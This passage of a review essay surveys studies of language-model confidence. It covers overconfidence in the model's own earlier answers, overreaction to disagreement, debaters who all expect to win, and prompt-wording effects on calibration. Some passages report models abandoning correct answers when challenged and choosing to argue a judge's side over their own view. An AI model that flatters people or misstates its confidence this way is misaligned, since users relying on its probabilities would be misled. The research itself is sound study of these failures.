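Kumaran, Fleming, Markeeva and their colleagues built an experiment on this difference and published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. An earlier version of the paper, *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, describes the experiment in detail.

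### Showing or hiding the first answer

In the main experiment, Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, answered 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. The model then saw each question again and could change its answer. Its first answer was still visible in half the conditions and replaced with "xx" in the other half.

The second message also mentioned another language model, with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%. This adviser agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or had its answer replaced by "xx". The adviser did not exist, so the researchers could set its answer and accuracy. Every question went through all 36 combinations. Chen and Risen's objection to Brehm therefore doesn't apply, because a first answer reveals as much about the model's leanings in the hidden condition as in the shown one.

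Kumaran and colleagues measured the model's confidence from its log-probabilities rather than asking it to state a number. The raw probabilities were too extreme, so they divided the scores used to compute them by 3.3, the value that best matched confidence to accuracy on 40,000 other questions. This turns a raw 0.99 into about 0.80. After the adjustment, the expected calibration error was 0.09. They then tracked the model's confidence in its first answer, even when it switched to the other answer.

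Gemma changed its earlier answer in 13.1% of trials when it could see that answer and in 32.5% when it could not. Without advice, it never changed a visible answer. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21 on average.

The trials without advice are the most informative because the model received no new information between its two answers, so its confidence should not have changed. On average, its confidence barely changed when its earlier answer was hidden (an excess of 0.001), but the excess was 0.210 when the answer was visible.

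Seeing the answer also raised confidence in larger models, by 0.18 in Gemma 3 27B and by 0.14 in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Without advice, GPT-4o's confidence was 0.14 too high when the answer was visible and 0.15 too low when it was hidden. About half of that gap therefore came from confidence lost when the answer was hidden, perhaps because the invitation to reconsider suggested that something was wrong.

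### Too much weight on disagreement

The same experiment compares how much advice changes a model's confidence with how much it should. Suppose a model is 80% confident in answer b, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says a. The chance that b is right and the adviser wrong is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the chance that b is wrong and the adviser right is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, confidence in b should fall to 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63. If the adviser agrees with the model instead, confidence in b should rise to about 0.90.

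When its first answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B responded almost correctly to supporting advice, updating by 1.1 times the Bayesian amount. For opposing advice, it updated by 2.6 times the Bayesian amount. In the example, opposing advice would lower its confidence from 0.80 to about 0.37, and it would switch answers.

A model should switch its answer only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Gemma switched far more readily. When the adviser had 50% accuracy, which is no better than a coin toss, Gemma usually switched unless its own confidence was above 0.77. This threshold was 0.92 for an adviser with 60% accuracy and 0.96 for one with 70%.

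When Gemma can see its first answer and an adviser contradicts it, the model's two errors partly cancel, because one raises its confidence in that answer and the other lowers it. This table gives Gemma's average confidence in its first answer, minus the confidence a Bayesian reasoner would have had.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.001 | +0.210 |
| Agrees | +0.051 | +0.090 |
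| Disagrees | −0.300 | +0.086 |

Relying on this cancellation would be unwise. When GPT-4o could see its earlier answer and received opposing advice, it was still underconfident by 0.25, and it abandoned the answer in 84% of those trials.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may teach models to defer to other people's opinions. But a model that simply deferred should also overreact to agreement, and Gemma barely did. *Not One Belief* (2026) found a similar asymmetry in longer conversations. It tracked the probability a model gives to the word "True" when asked whether its own answer is true. That probability changed mainly when someone contradicted the answer, and hardly changed when someone agreed or asked again.

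Newer models differ in how they respond to contradiction. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro was stable when challenged, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was extremely susceptible to being told outright that it was wrong. This was despite Claude's tendency to state higher confidence in its correct answers.

A user may not be able to see this from the numbers a model states. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested models on spatial and physical reasoning and found that three identical assertions could make a model abandon a correct answer, after which it reported essentially the same confidence as before. This can be consistent with the large drops in Gemma's confidence because the two studies measured different things. If a model is 90% confident in b, then switches to a with 90% confidence, its stated confidence hasn't changed, but its implied confidence in b has fallen to at most 10%.

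Asking a model "are you sure?" is therefore a poor way to check whether its stated probability is distorted. If the patient from the earlier examples doubts the advice to get treated, the model may lower its estimate of the risk much further than the objection justifies, and the new estimate could be less accurate than the original.

### Copying, ownership or evidence?

Language models tend to repeat text already in their context. The experiment measured the probability of the answer token, so the rise in confidence might just be a tendency to write "b" again after seeing "b".

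To test whether a model simply copies its earlier answer, Kumaran and colleagues asked which of two numbers was even and, in some trials, presented the wrong answer as the model's own. Gemma changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time but its real answer only 8.8% of the time, so its response depended on the question and not just on the earlier answer. This doesn't rule out copying in the main experiment, because picking the even number is easy for any model. A tendency to repeat earlier answers could be overcome on such an easy question but still determine the answer to a harder one.

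Another possibility is that models rely more on what is written in the conversation than on what they recall from training. The researchers invented 400 cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt, so the model had nothing to recall. The bias persisted. The model changed 17.2% of its answers when it could see them and 33.2% when they were hidden.

In the third control, Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the first answer had come from another model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer about equally often whether that answer was visible (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%). This is much better evidence against copying than the even-number test, because a tendency to repeat a visible answer should not depend on which model is said to have given it. For this control, they report how often Gemma changed the answer but not what happened to its confidence.

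The researchers conclude that the model is irrationally attached to its own answers, but an earlier answer can be legitimate evidence. If a model's calculations vary a little from one prompt to the next, its first answer is like a second opinion and deserves some weight, just as someone who has half forgotten the evidence can reasonably give weight to the verdict they remember. The other-model control doesn't settle this, because the prompt gave that model's accuracy as "unknown". A cautious reasoner might ignore a source of unknown quality and still trust its own earlier work. Telling Gemma that the other model was about as accurate as Gemma itself would have been a fairer test.

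Even so, Gemma gave its earlier answer too much weight. It answered about 76% of such questions correctly. If an independent judge of equal accuracy agrees with it, its confidence should rise from 0.76 to 0.91, an increase of 0.15. An increase of 0.21 would require a judge who is right about 91% of the time. The model's first answer is also far from independent, since it draws on the same knowledge as the second.

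Comparing confidence with accuracy is a more direct check. When Gemma could see its earlier answer and received no advice, it never changed that answer, so its accuracy stayed the same while its confidence rose by about 0.21. Its calibration error was 0.09, so if the test questions resembled those used for calibration, it was initially underconfident by at most 0.09 on average. At least 0.12 of the increase was therefore unjustified, whatever caused it.

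### The same answer in the user's turn

A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, with markers that separate the user's text from the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, used these markers to change who appeared to have given an answer. They put the same answer to a multiple-choice question in either the model's turn or the user's, then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct.

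They tested six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and asked for confidence in three ways. All three gave higher figures when the answer appeared to be the model's own:

- the probability of the word "true" when asked whether the answer was correct rose by 15.8 percentage points on average
- a percentage from 0 to 100 rose by 18.1 points
- a choice of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", converted to numbers, rose by 26.8 points

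The last two measures are of verbal confidence, so the effect extends beyond the kind of token probabilities that Kumaran and colleagues measured. It varied widely between models. On the percentage scale, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 for Qwen3 30B. The average effect was in the same direction for mathematics problems, questions about common misconceptions, and questions without listed options. For GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, the three measures rose by 8, 11 and 22 points.

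Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues think a model implicitly trusts its own answers because it assumes it would not have given an answer it did not believe. That assumption was usually false in their main experiment, because they placed each of the four options in the assistant's turn, one at a time. Three of the four were therefore wrong, and the model had typically not chosen them. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but it totaled between about 200% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

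The prompts in this comparison used "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other, and they introduced the question differently. Some of the effect may therefore come from the wording rather than the position of the answer.

The proposed remedy is to move the model's answer into the user's turn before asking for confidence. This requires no retraining, and it reduced the average expected calibration error from 0.29 to 0.19 for the "true" measure, from 0.61 to 0.43 for percentages and from 0.50 to 0.24 for phrases. An error of 0.43 is still very large. The improvement also does not show that the model judges an answer more carefully when it seems to be someone else's, because the models were so overconfident that almost any change that lowered their confidence in every answer would have improved calibration. Comparing AUROC would show whether they also became better at telling right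 answers from wrong ones.

Ownership is also not the main reason these models are overconfident. Developers turn a base model, which only predicts text, into an assistant through *instruction tuning*, which trains it further to respond to requests. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured each model's log-probability confidence before and after this training. The average calibration error was 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 for the tuned ones, rising to 0.22 with the chat markers added. Accuracy improved by 3.7 points with tuning and a further 1.1 with the markers. An assistant's confidence may therefore be much too high before it has given any answer.

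### Newer models and reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, which might help them reconsider an earlier answer. This did not eliminate the bias in o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Kumaran and colleagues found that it changed its answer 18.1% of the time when the earlier answer was visible and 42.6% of the time when it was hidden. They could not measure the model's confidence because OpenAI does not release the necessary probabilities. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) likewise found that models rate their own actions too favourably and that a larger reasoning budget brings no consistent improvement.

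Statements in a model's own voice seem to have a particularly strong influence on its reasoning. *Nudgeability* (2026) compared first-person signals of confidence with signals credited to an expert. In most of the tests on reasoning models, the first-person version shifted behaviour at least as much as the expert version. For Qwen3-32B, on one set of questions, the first-person version shifted behaviour by 38 points and the expert version by 14, but the two had about equal effects on another set.

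Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, asked eight models for their positions on 78 moral dilemmas, using a seven-point scale. They then showed each model a position it had not favoured, presented as its own earlier answer, the user's or another AI's. GPT-4o came to prefer this position to its original one in 91% of trials when the position was presented as its own, 44% when it was presented as the user's and 17% when it was presented as another AI's.

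The effect was much smaller in five mostly newer models. They adopted a position described as their own in 12% to 42% of trials, which exceeded the rate for a position described as another AI's by 5 points (GPT-5.4) to 27 points (Qwen-3.7-Max). A model that can tell it never held the planted position would be right to ignore it, so the smaller effect might reflect better detection of false claims rather than less attachment to real answers.

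Wang and Koch also varied the wording and found that the word "your" accounted for most of the effect. This makes the difference in wording between Sanz-Guerrero's prompts harder to dismiss. The wording made no difference in GPT-5.4.

Wang and Koch then argued for each model's original position. Each model kept between 26% and 86% of the positions it had adopted. They take this as a sign of commitment, but they looked only at trials where the model had already accepted the planted position, the same kind of selection that misled Brehm. The model's original preference was probably weak on those dilemmas, so it might often have kept the planted position even without any commitment.

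Current models can still fail to give up an answer when they should. *DERELAB* (2026) gave models new information that sometimes changed the correct answer to a question. When it did, GPT-5.1 kept its first answer in 43% of conversations and Qwen3-32B in 48%. The study had no condition that hid the first answer, so we can't tell whether seeing that answer made the models keep it or they failed to work out what the new information implied. GPT-5.1's tendency to keep its answer also had a benefit, since irrelevant information led it to a wrong change less than 1% of the time.

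### Training data as a possible cause

A model might stick to its answers without especially trusting them. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same mistake in either the user's turn or the model's own unfinished reply and checked whether the model still reached the right answer. Across 14 models without reasoning training, the average "blind spot" was 64.5%. A model would score about 65% if it reached the right answer after 80% of the mistakes in the user's turn but only 28% of the same mistakes in its own reply.

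Tsui traces this to training examples. In the ordinary instruction-tuning datasets examined, the typical reply contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction, whereas replies written by reasoning models often contain dozens. Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89%, so these models could often correct themselves even though their training examples rarely included self-correction. The lack of such examples is a simpler explanation than a drive to be consistent, and it suggests that different training could fix the problem.

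Tests with planted mistakes probably exaggerate how much it matters in ordinary use whether an error appears in the model's turn or the user's. When Tsui moved models' own errors to the user's turn, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them. They may not have known how to correct the rest.

Tsui's setting is close to that of a model that recommends treatment and then states the chance of illness in the same reply. Gemma corrected most of its planted answers in the even-number test, but a new message had invited it to reconsider, and a model in the middle of a reply gets no such message.

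### From factual answers to recommendations

Both main experiments asked factual questions rather than requesting advice. If a model has answered "25.3", lowering its confidence in 25.3 undermines that answer. But a model can recommend treatment and still put the risk of illness at 0.3 without undermining its advice, so the bias might raise its confidence in the advice but not the risk it states. If the model instead treats "you should have the treatment" as though it meant "you are ill", the stated risk could rise just as confidence in a factual answer does.

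The shown-or-hidden design could tell these apart. A researcher would have a model recommend for or against treatment, then ask it for the chance of illness with the recommendation visible, replaced by "xx", or credited to another adviser with a stated record of accuracy. The most useful cases would be those like the patient with a 0.3 chance of illness, where treatment is the right advice even though illness is unlikely. A model that confused "treatment is advisable" with "illness is likely" would raise its stated probability in these cases.

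Moving the answer to the user's turn would work less well for advice than for facts. If a user reports that someone recommended treatment, the model may reasonably infer that the recommender saw signs of illness, and so raise its estimate. Leaving the recommendation out of the conversation would be safer.

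## Models told to argue a side in a debate

A model may have some reason to be confident in an answer it chose itself, but in a debate the researcher assigns its side. If the model becomes more confident as it argues, that can't be because it chose the stronger case.

### Two debaters who both expect to win

Prasad (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, staged 60 debates on six policy motions between ten leading models of the time, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. Each debate had three rounds, and after each round both models privately rated their chance of winning from 0 to 100.

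Policy motions have no correct answer to look up, but the debaters' confidence can still be checked. One side wins each debate, so the two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100%, and average confidence across all debaters should be 50%, however skilled they are. A model facing an identical copy of itself has no advantage in skill, so it should say 50% unless one side of the motion is easier to argue.

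| Opponent | Average confidence at the start | Average confidence at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 83% |
| An identical copy | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| An identical copy, with both told their chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

In debates between different models, the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning added up to about 146% on average at the start and 166% at the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their chances at 75% or higher.

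Average confidence started high and then rose by about 10 points, when it should have stayed the same. A debater who has just made a good rebuttal can reasonably become more confident, but the opponent should then become less confident by the same amount.

Telling the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50% removed the excess in their opening estimates, but only about a third of the later rise. The models could evidently repeat the right number just after reading it. Their estimates then rose as the debate went on, although the average should not change in an evenly matched debate.

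The 50% standard is a little less exact for a single debater than for a pair. Prasad used AI judges, and they favoured the side opposing the motion. If they also favoured that side when a model debated its copy, the correct probability of winning would be above 50% for the copy opposing the motion and below 50% for the other. The average of the two would still be 50%, so the judges' bias cannot explain the results in the table.

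### Playing the part of a confident debater

A model told to debate might state high confidence as part of the role. The private ratings make this less likely, since an inflated number can't influence an opponent who doesn't see it. But the instruction to argue a side was still in the conversation, so the model could have stayed in the role when giving those ratings too.

Prasad also compared the models' ratings with the reasoning they wrote in a private scratchpad, and the two sometimes disagreed. In those cases the model may have been role-playing when it gave the rating, but it is equally possible that the written reasoning had little to do with how it arrived at the number. The scratchpad therefore can't be treated as the model's real opinion.

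In another version, the opponent could see the ratings, and confidence still rose. The prompt for that version also mentioned the 50% chance, so this is not a clean test of whether models overstate their confidence when an opponent can see it.

Prasad asked for the ratings as bets, which makes them harder to interpret. Suppose a debater gains its stake if it wins and loses the same amount if it loses. At a 50% chance of winning, every stake has an expected return of zero, so betting 90 is no worse than betting 10. At 60%, the best bet is 100. Unlike a proper scoring rule, such a bet does not reward a debater for stating the probability it believes. The models may well have treated the bet as a request for their confidence, but a study that used a proper scoring rule would leave less doubt.

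### Is the assigned side to blame?

The debates show that the models were overconfident, but not that arguing a side made them so. Cho and Koshiyama found that models already tend to overrate a plan's chance of success, and the same tendency may lead them to overrate their chance of winning a debate. To test this, a model with no side could read the same speeches and estimate each debater's chance of winning. If its estimates also added up to 166%, the assigned side would not be the cause. Schwardmann and colleagues could make this kind of comparison for human debaters because they also questioned the adjudicators.

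Models can also be extremely overconfident in discussions where nobody assigns them a side. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) had copies of the same model discuss a problem and revise their answers. On a set of hard arithmetic problems, Ministral reported an average confidence of 98.1 out of 100 but got only 14.4% of its answers right. Across the models tested, 78.5% to 95.6% of confidence ratings were exactly 100. Ratings this high can hardly rise, so this kind of experiment can't show whether arguing makes a model more confident.

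Qwen's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well after a discussion than after it reviewed its work alone. Its confidence was 1.4 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones after a discussion, compared with 4.2 points higher after a solo review. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) found that confidence became slightly better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones between the first and second rounds of discussion, with AUROC rising from 0.535 to 0.606. These results don't conflict, because a second look could help a little, and help more without other participants. In that paper, a model's confidence in round two correlated much more strongly with its confidence in round one (0.69) than with whether the answer was correct (0.10).

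### From winning the debate to believing the claim

A model can be confident of winning a debate without believing that its assigned position is true. For example, a model that argues for treatment can expect to persuade the judge while putting the chance of illness at 0.3, just as a lawyer can expect to win a case for a client who is probably guilty. To learn whether advocacy distorts a model's probabilities, researchers have to ask it how likely the claim is to be true, not how likely it is to win.

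In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) ran a closely related test on GPT-4o. They had it write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one about the normal distribution as a control. They then told it that the next task was unrelated and asked it to rate Putin on four seven-point scales, using its broad knowledge rather than the essay.

The larger of two experiments had 900 runs. In half of them, the researchers ordered the model to write a particular essay. In the other half, they told the model it could choose freely, but that one kind of essay would be more useful to them. This table gives the average rating in standard deviations, where zero is the average across all runs.

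| Essay | Ordered | "Chosen" |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.85 | +1.24 |
| Control | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The model's ratings shifted toward the side its essay argued even when it had no choice about what to write. The gap between the two sides was 1.76 standard deviations when the model was assigned a side and 2.32 when it appeared to have a choice, so writing an assigned essay produced about three quarters of the full effect. Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5 rate the essays and found that differences in quality did not explain the extra effect of choice.

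It is misleading to call these effects enormous by human standards, as the researchers do, because people differ a great deal in their opinions of a politician, while repeated runs of one model probably differ much less. A modest shift on a seven-point scale can therefore amount to several standard deviations for a model. The experiment also can't show how far a probability would move, because the ratings are opinions about a leader, with no outcome to check them against.

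### The author or the text?

Lehr and colleagues compare the extra effect of choice to cognitive dissonance, which Brehm used to explain his students' toaster ratings. In a commentary, *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins and colleagues object that GPT-4o's ratings follow an essay's slant whoever wrote it, so the model is responding to the text rather than to having written it. Lehr and colleagues answered in *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025) that new data invalidate this evidence, and that they never claimed the model was sentient.

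The dispute matters mainly because the cause of the shift determines how to get an honest probability. Presenting the essay as someone else's should help if authorship causes the shift, but the essay has to be removed if the text causes it. Other evidence shows that text alone can be enough. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that one-sided arguments in the prompt steered models' answers on divisive questions, and that the content of the arguments consistently explained the effect.

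Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, separated the effect of authorship from the effect of content more cleanly. They told each of seven models to argue for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. The same model then answered the question normally in a new conversation. If it was right, the researchers showed it the argument and asked again. The models abandoned their correct answers 48.7% of the time on average when the argument was anonymous, and 55.7% of the time when the prompt said the model had written it earlier.

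The label added 7 points to an already large effect. GPT-5.1 went from 23.4% to 30.4%, while one small Qwen model went from 64.3% to 83.0%. Even the extra 7 points may be partly reasonable. The researchers told the model that it had produced the argument when asked the same question, but not that they had ordered it to defend a wrong answer, so it could have taken the argument as an honest second opinion.

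The length of the argument made little difference. One-sentence arguments changed answers 48.4% of the time and ten-sentence arguments 50.2%, although two of the smaller models changed their answers more often with the longer version. If giving a recommendation works the same way, asking a model to keep its reasons short would do little to stop them from changing the probability it states afterward.

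A model's own arguments might be especially persuasive to it, even without a label, because it can tailor them to what persuades it. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), Claude Opus tried to persuade other models to change their verdicts. In most conditions it succeeded more often against its own model family, by 15 to 57 percentage points. The effect was smaller and less consistent for GPT-5.4, and it reversed on one test.

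But Claude may be easier to persuade than the other judges, whoever is arguing. Nikeghbal and colleagues found that the identity of the model being challenged explained 76.7% of the variation in their results, while the identity of the model that wrote the argument explained only 12.0%. Showing self-persuasion would require comparing how Claude responds to its own arguments with how it responds to other models' arguments.

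### When the other side replies

A debater also reads the opponent's case, which can push its views toward the opponent's side. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, had pairs of models debate moral dilemmas and whether to answer unsafe requests, and asked each model for its own view before and after. GPT-5 switched sides on 54.7% of the questions and Claude 4 Sonnet on 24.9%. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5's agreement moved an average of 29.2 points away from its original position, and Claude's moved 19.1.

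This differs from the result for Schwardmann and colleagues' human debaters, who remained about as far apart after hearing the other side. It is also very different from the growing confidence in Prasad's debates, though a model could become surer that it is winning and less sure that it is right. Nobody has measured both in the same debate.

Part of the movement comes from how Geng and colleagues measured it. If a model's first rating is 90 partly by chance, its next is likely to be lower even without a debate, and they count that drop as movement away from its position. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a shift of 29 points, though. When GPT-5 did some research on political questions instead of debating, it changed only 1.7% of its stated beliefs. Those questions differed from the ones debated, so this is only a rough guide to how much its answers vary by chance.

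It is also unclear whether Geng and colleagues assigned the sides at random, and they looked for questions on which the models disagreed. Many models were probably arguing for the answer they would have given anyway. If so, the results show how an opponent's arguments affect a model, but provide little evidence about the effect of having to argue for a position.

The side a model chooses to argue also doesn't reliably show what it believes. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) measured models' opinions on subjective questions, then let them choose which position to defend to a judge who held the opposite opinion. The models tended to choose the judge's side over their own. If a model did the same with a client, its advice could reflect what the client wants to hear, even if it would state a different view when asked separately.

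### What an adviser has in common with a debater

A model that gives advice usually writes reasons for one side and reads no reply, so it is more like GPT-4o in the essay experiment than like the debaters. It also chooses what to recommend, and the essay experiment suggests that the shift is larger when the model appears to have a choice. But a model that weighed the evidence properly before making a recommendation may have less bias to correct when it states a probability.

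None of these experiments assigned a model a side at random and then scored its probability for a factual claim, as Schwardmann and colleagues did with people. A researcher could easily do this by tossing a coin to decide whether a model argues for or against treating a patient, then asking it for the probability that the patient is ill. If the arguments used only facts already in the records, the models on each side should give the same average probability. If the averages differed, a comparison with models that argued neither side would show which side had shifted.

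## Changing the form of the request while the question stays the same

The timing and wording of a request for a probability can change the number a model states, even if nobody asks for advice. If adding a request for a recommendation also changes the form of the probability question, the change in form alone could produce what looks like distortion from giving advice.

### Confidence before, with and after an answer

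Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, gave three models from 2024 multiple-choice science questions in groups of ten. In their method, *Answer-Free Confidence Estimation*, a model estimates, without answering the ten questions, how many it can answer correctly. It answers them in a separate prompt. For comparison, the models also answered ten questions and estimated in the same reply how many they had got right.

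This table gives the expected calibration error in percentage points, averaged over physics, chemistry and biology. The first figure in each cell is for answering before estimating, and the second is for estimating without answering.

| Questions | Llama 3 70B | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 15.8 → 14.0 | 35.2 → 15.9 | 9.8 → 10.1 |
| College | 19.7 → 12.7 | 30.6 → 9.4 | 15.7 → 13.9 |
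| Expert | 38.6 → 16.8 | 50.2 → 16.1 | 28.1 → 15.7 |

The method helped most on expert questions, where the models were most overconfident, but it could worsen calibration on easy ones. Llama and Claude got about 90% of the college biology questions right, and leaving out the answers raised their calibration error to 17.1 points, from 5.0 for Llama and 7.9 for Claude. Simply lowering all of a model's estimates would produce much the same results, because lower estimates improve calibration where confidence was too high and worsen it where confidence was about right. GPT-4o did better than that because its estimates also followed question difficulty more closely.

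The effect was even larger on 100 hard factual questions from a test called SimpleQA. GPT-4o got 36% right whether or not it estimated its score first. It put its accuracy at 78% on average after answering, and at 25% without answering, so it went from 42 points too high to 11 points too low. (Xu and colleagues give a calibration error of 6 for the second case, but the error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.)

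The models did worst, or close to it, when they gave each answer and its confidence together. The average error was 27.0 points for Llama, 33.2 for Claude and 23.2 for GPT-4o, compared with 14.5, 13.8 and 13.2 when they gave their confidence without answering. Xu and colleagues report a 58.4% reduction in error for GPT-4o, but they seem to have swapped the averages for GPT-4o and Claude. The reduction for GPT-4o was 43%.

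Answering may not be what made the models overconfident. When Claude listed several possible answers with a probability for each, its error fell to 16.3, nearly as low as when it gave no answers, so considering alternatives may have been enough to lower the error. The same request did little to reduce GPT-4o's error, which was still 21.7.

A count of correct answers out of ten is also of limited use to someone making a single decision. A model can correctly predict that seven of its ten diagnoses will be right without being able to identify the three wrong ones, but a patient needs to know whether one particular diagnosis is right.

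Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five smaller open models estimated their chance of answering a question correctly, answered it, and then estimated the chance that their answer was right. In almost every comparison, the later estimate was better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more accurately. The improvement was usually modest and was largest in mathematics. Logic questions were a partial exception, because the two commercial models' earlier estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones more accurately than their later ones.

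An earlier comparison supports the same conclusion. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) asked six open models for their confidence on trivia questions and used it to predict whether each answer was right. The predictions were correct 69% of the time on average when the models had answered first and 66% when they had not. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been correct 63% of the time, so neither form of the request improved the predictions much.

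### How answering can both inform and inflate

These results are compatible because answering a question can make a model's probabilities better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but also too high overall. Suppose a model is given ten mathematics problems and will solve six. Beforehand, it can't distinguish those six from the rest, so it gives each problem a 60% chance. After working through them, it gives 95% to the six it solved and 65% to the four it got wrong.

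| | Before answering | After answering |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 60% | 83% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.29 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The later estimates are far too high on average, but they are more useful because they help identify which solutions are more likely to be correct. Answering worsened calibration error but improved AUROC, so a study that measured only one of these would miss the opposite effect on the other.

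The balance should depend on how much information a model gains by answering. Xu and colleagues' multiple-choice questions needed only a letter, and writing "B" gives a model little new information. A mathematics problem requires working through steps, which may reveal that a method has failed. Kale gives roughly this explanation for the larger gain in mathematics.

This explanation is sensible, but some of Kale's other results fit it poorly. Kale also trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict whether an answer is right from a model's internal activity, on the five open models. Reading that activity after the answer instead of before it raised the probes' AUROC only from 0.634 to 0.668 in mathematics, compared with a rise from 0.628 to 0.722 in logic. For these models at least, working through a mathematics problem seems to have added less information than the explanation suggests.

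The two studies also did not separate the effect of writing out the working from the effect of stating an answer. A researcher could do so by having a model write out its working, then asking for its confidence either just before or just after it states the final answer. Since the working would be the same, any difference in confidence would come from stating the answer.

If a model states the chance of illness before working through the patient's records, no recommendation can have distorted the figure, but it may be less accurate. The model can work through the records without first deciding what the patient should do.

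### Reports that hardly depend on the answer

In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) argue instead that models are overconfident because they largely ignore the answer they have given. The paper studies factual questions, not recommendations.

Researchers paired the same question with different answers and compared the probabilities that a model gave to each possible confidence rating. They measured the difference between two sets of probabilities on a scale from 0, for identical sets, to about 0.69. For Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, most differences were close to zero. Confidence stayed high even when the researchers replaced the answer with meaningless filler.

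This seems to contradict the case for Answer-Free Confidence Estimation, in which models do better when they have no answer to consider. But a confidence report can ignore the answer and still be perfectly calibrated. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) showed this with a simulation in *Calibration Is Not Enough*. They gave each question a difficulty, drawn evenly from 0 to 1, and set the probability of a correct answer to one minus the difficulty. A forecaster who knew only the difficulty had a calibration error of zero and an AUROC of 0.83.

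Ignoring the answer therefore doesn't by itself make a model overconfident, but it leaves the model unable to tell a good answer from a bad one to the same question. If a model estimates a 70% chance of getting a question right, it can reasonably put 70% on the answer it gives. But if it also puts 70% on each of the other three options when a researcher supplies them, the four probabilities add up to 280%. This may partly explain why the totals in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' experiment were so far above 100%.

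Seo and colleagues trained models to give different confidence ratings to right and wrong answers, which cut Gemma's calibration error on trivia from 21.9 to 6.2 points. They take this as support for their diagnosis that the models were poorly calibrated because their ratings ignored the answer. But an existing method that trains stated confidence to match correctness did about as well, with an error of 5.7, so the improvement doesn't show that the diagnosis is right. Telling Gemma to consider its own answer, without any training, barely helped (21.4).

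Two studies of models' internal workings explain stated confidence differently. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced inflated confidence to a small set of components that respond to the answer a model has committed to, largely regardless of whether that answer is correct. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) located the signal behind stated confidence just after the answer and interpreted it as a check of how well the answer fits the question. Both accounts may be right, since a model could run such a check badly.

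The probability a model states depends partly on the answer it is rating. Kim and Kang placed various answers in a model's reply and had it write only the probability that the answer was correct. Answers that belonged to a different question got 18% on average, so the models could detect answers that made no sense. They were much worse at detecting plausible mistakes. The correct answer got only 5.6 percentage points more than another model's wrong answer to the same question, and in 22% of pairs it got less.

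The wording of a correct answer mattered about twice as much. On trivia questions with several accepted spellings, the standard form of the answer, which was also the one the models usually wrote themselves, got 11.4 points more than an equally correct alternative. A model's own wrong answer got 4.4 points more than another model's wrong answer, although the prompt did not identify whose answer it was. Models may therefore favour an answer because it is the one they are most likely to write, rather than because they remember giving it.

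These findings are somewhat reassuring if they carry over to advice, because a confidence report that hardly depends on whether the answer was "treat" or "don't treat" can't move far towards either. But giving any answer might still raise a model's confidence. The filler experiment doesn't rule that out, because its prompt still had filler where the answer would go. These experiments also measured only confidence in an answer, and a model might still change its stated chance of illness to fit its advice.

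### The same answer after different instructions

The wording around an answer can change measured confidence as much as anything in the answer itself, and log-probability confidence is especially sensitive to it. Kim and Kang kept the answers fixed and tested five open models on four sets of questions. After a bare question, average log-probability confidence was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. Inside the prompt that had originally produced the answers, it was above accuracy in all 20.

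The AUROC of log-probability confidence rose from 0.568 to 0.757, so more than its scale had changed. Kim and Kang recorded verbal confidence once and kept it fixed, and its AUROC was 0.702. A researcher would therefore conclude that verbal confidence was the better guide in the first case but the worse one in the second. The better-calibrated measure also changed in 8 of the 20 combinations.

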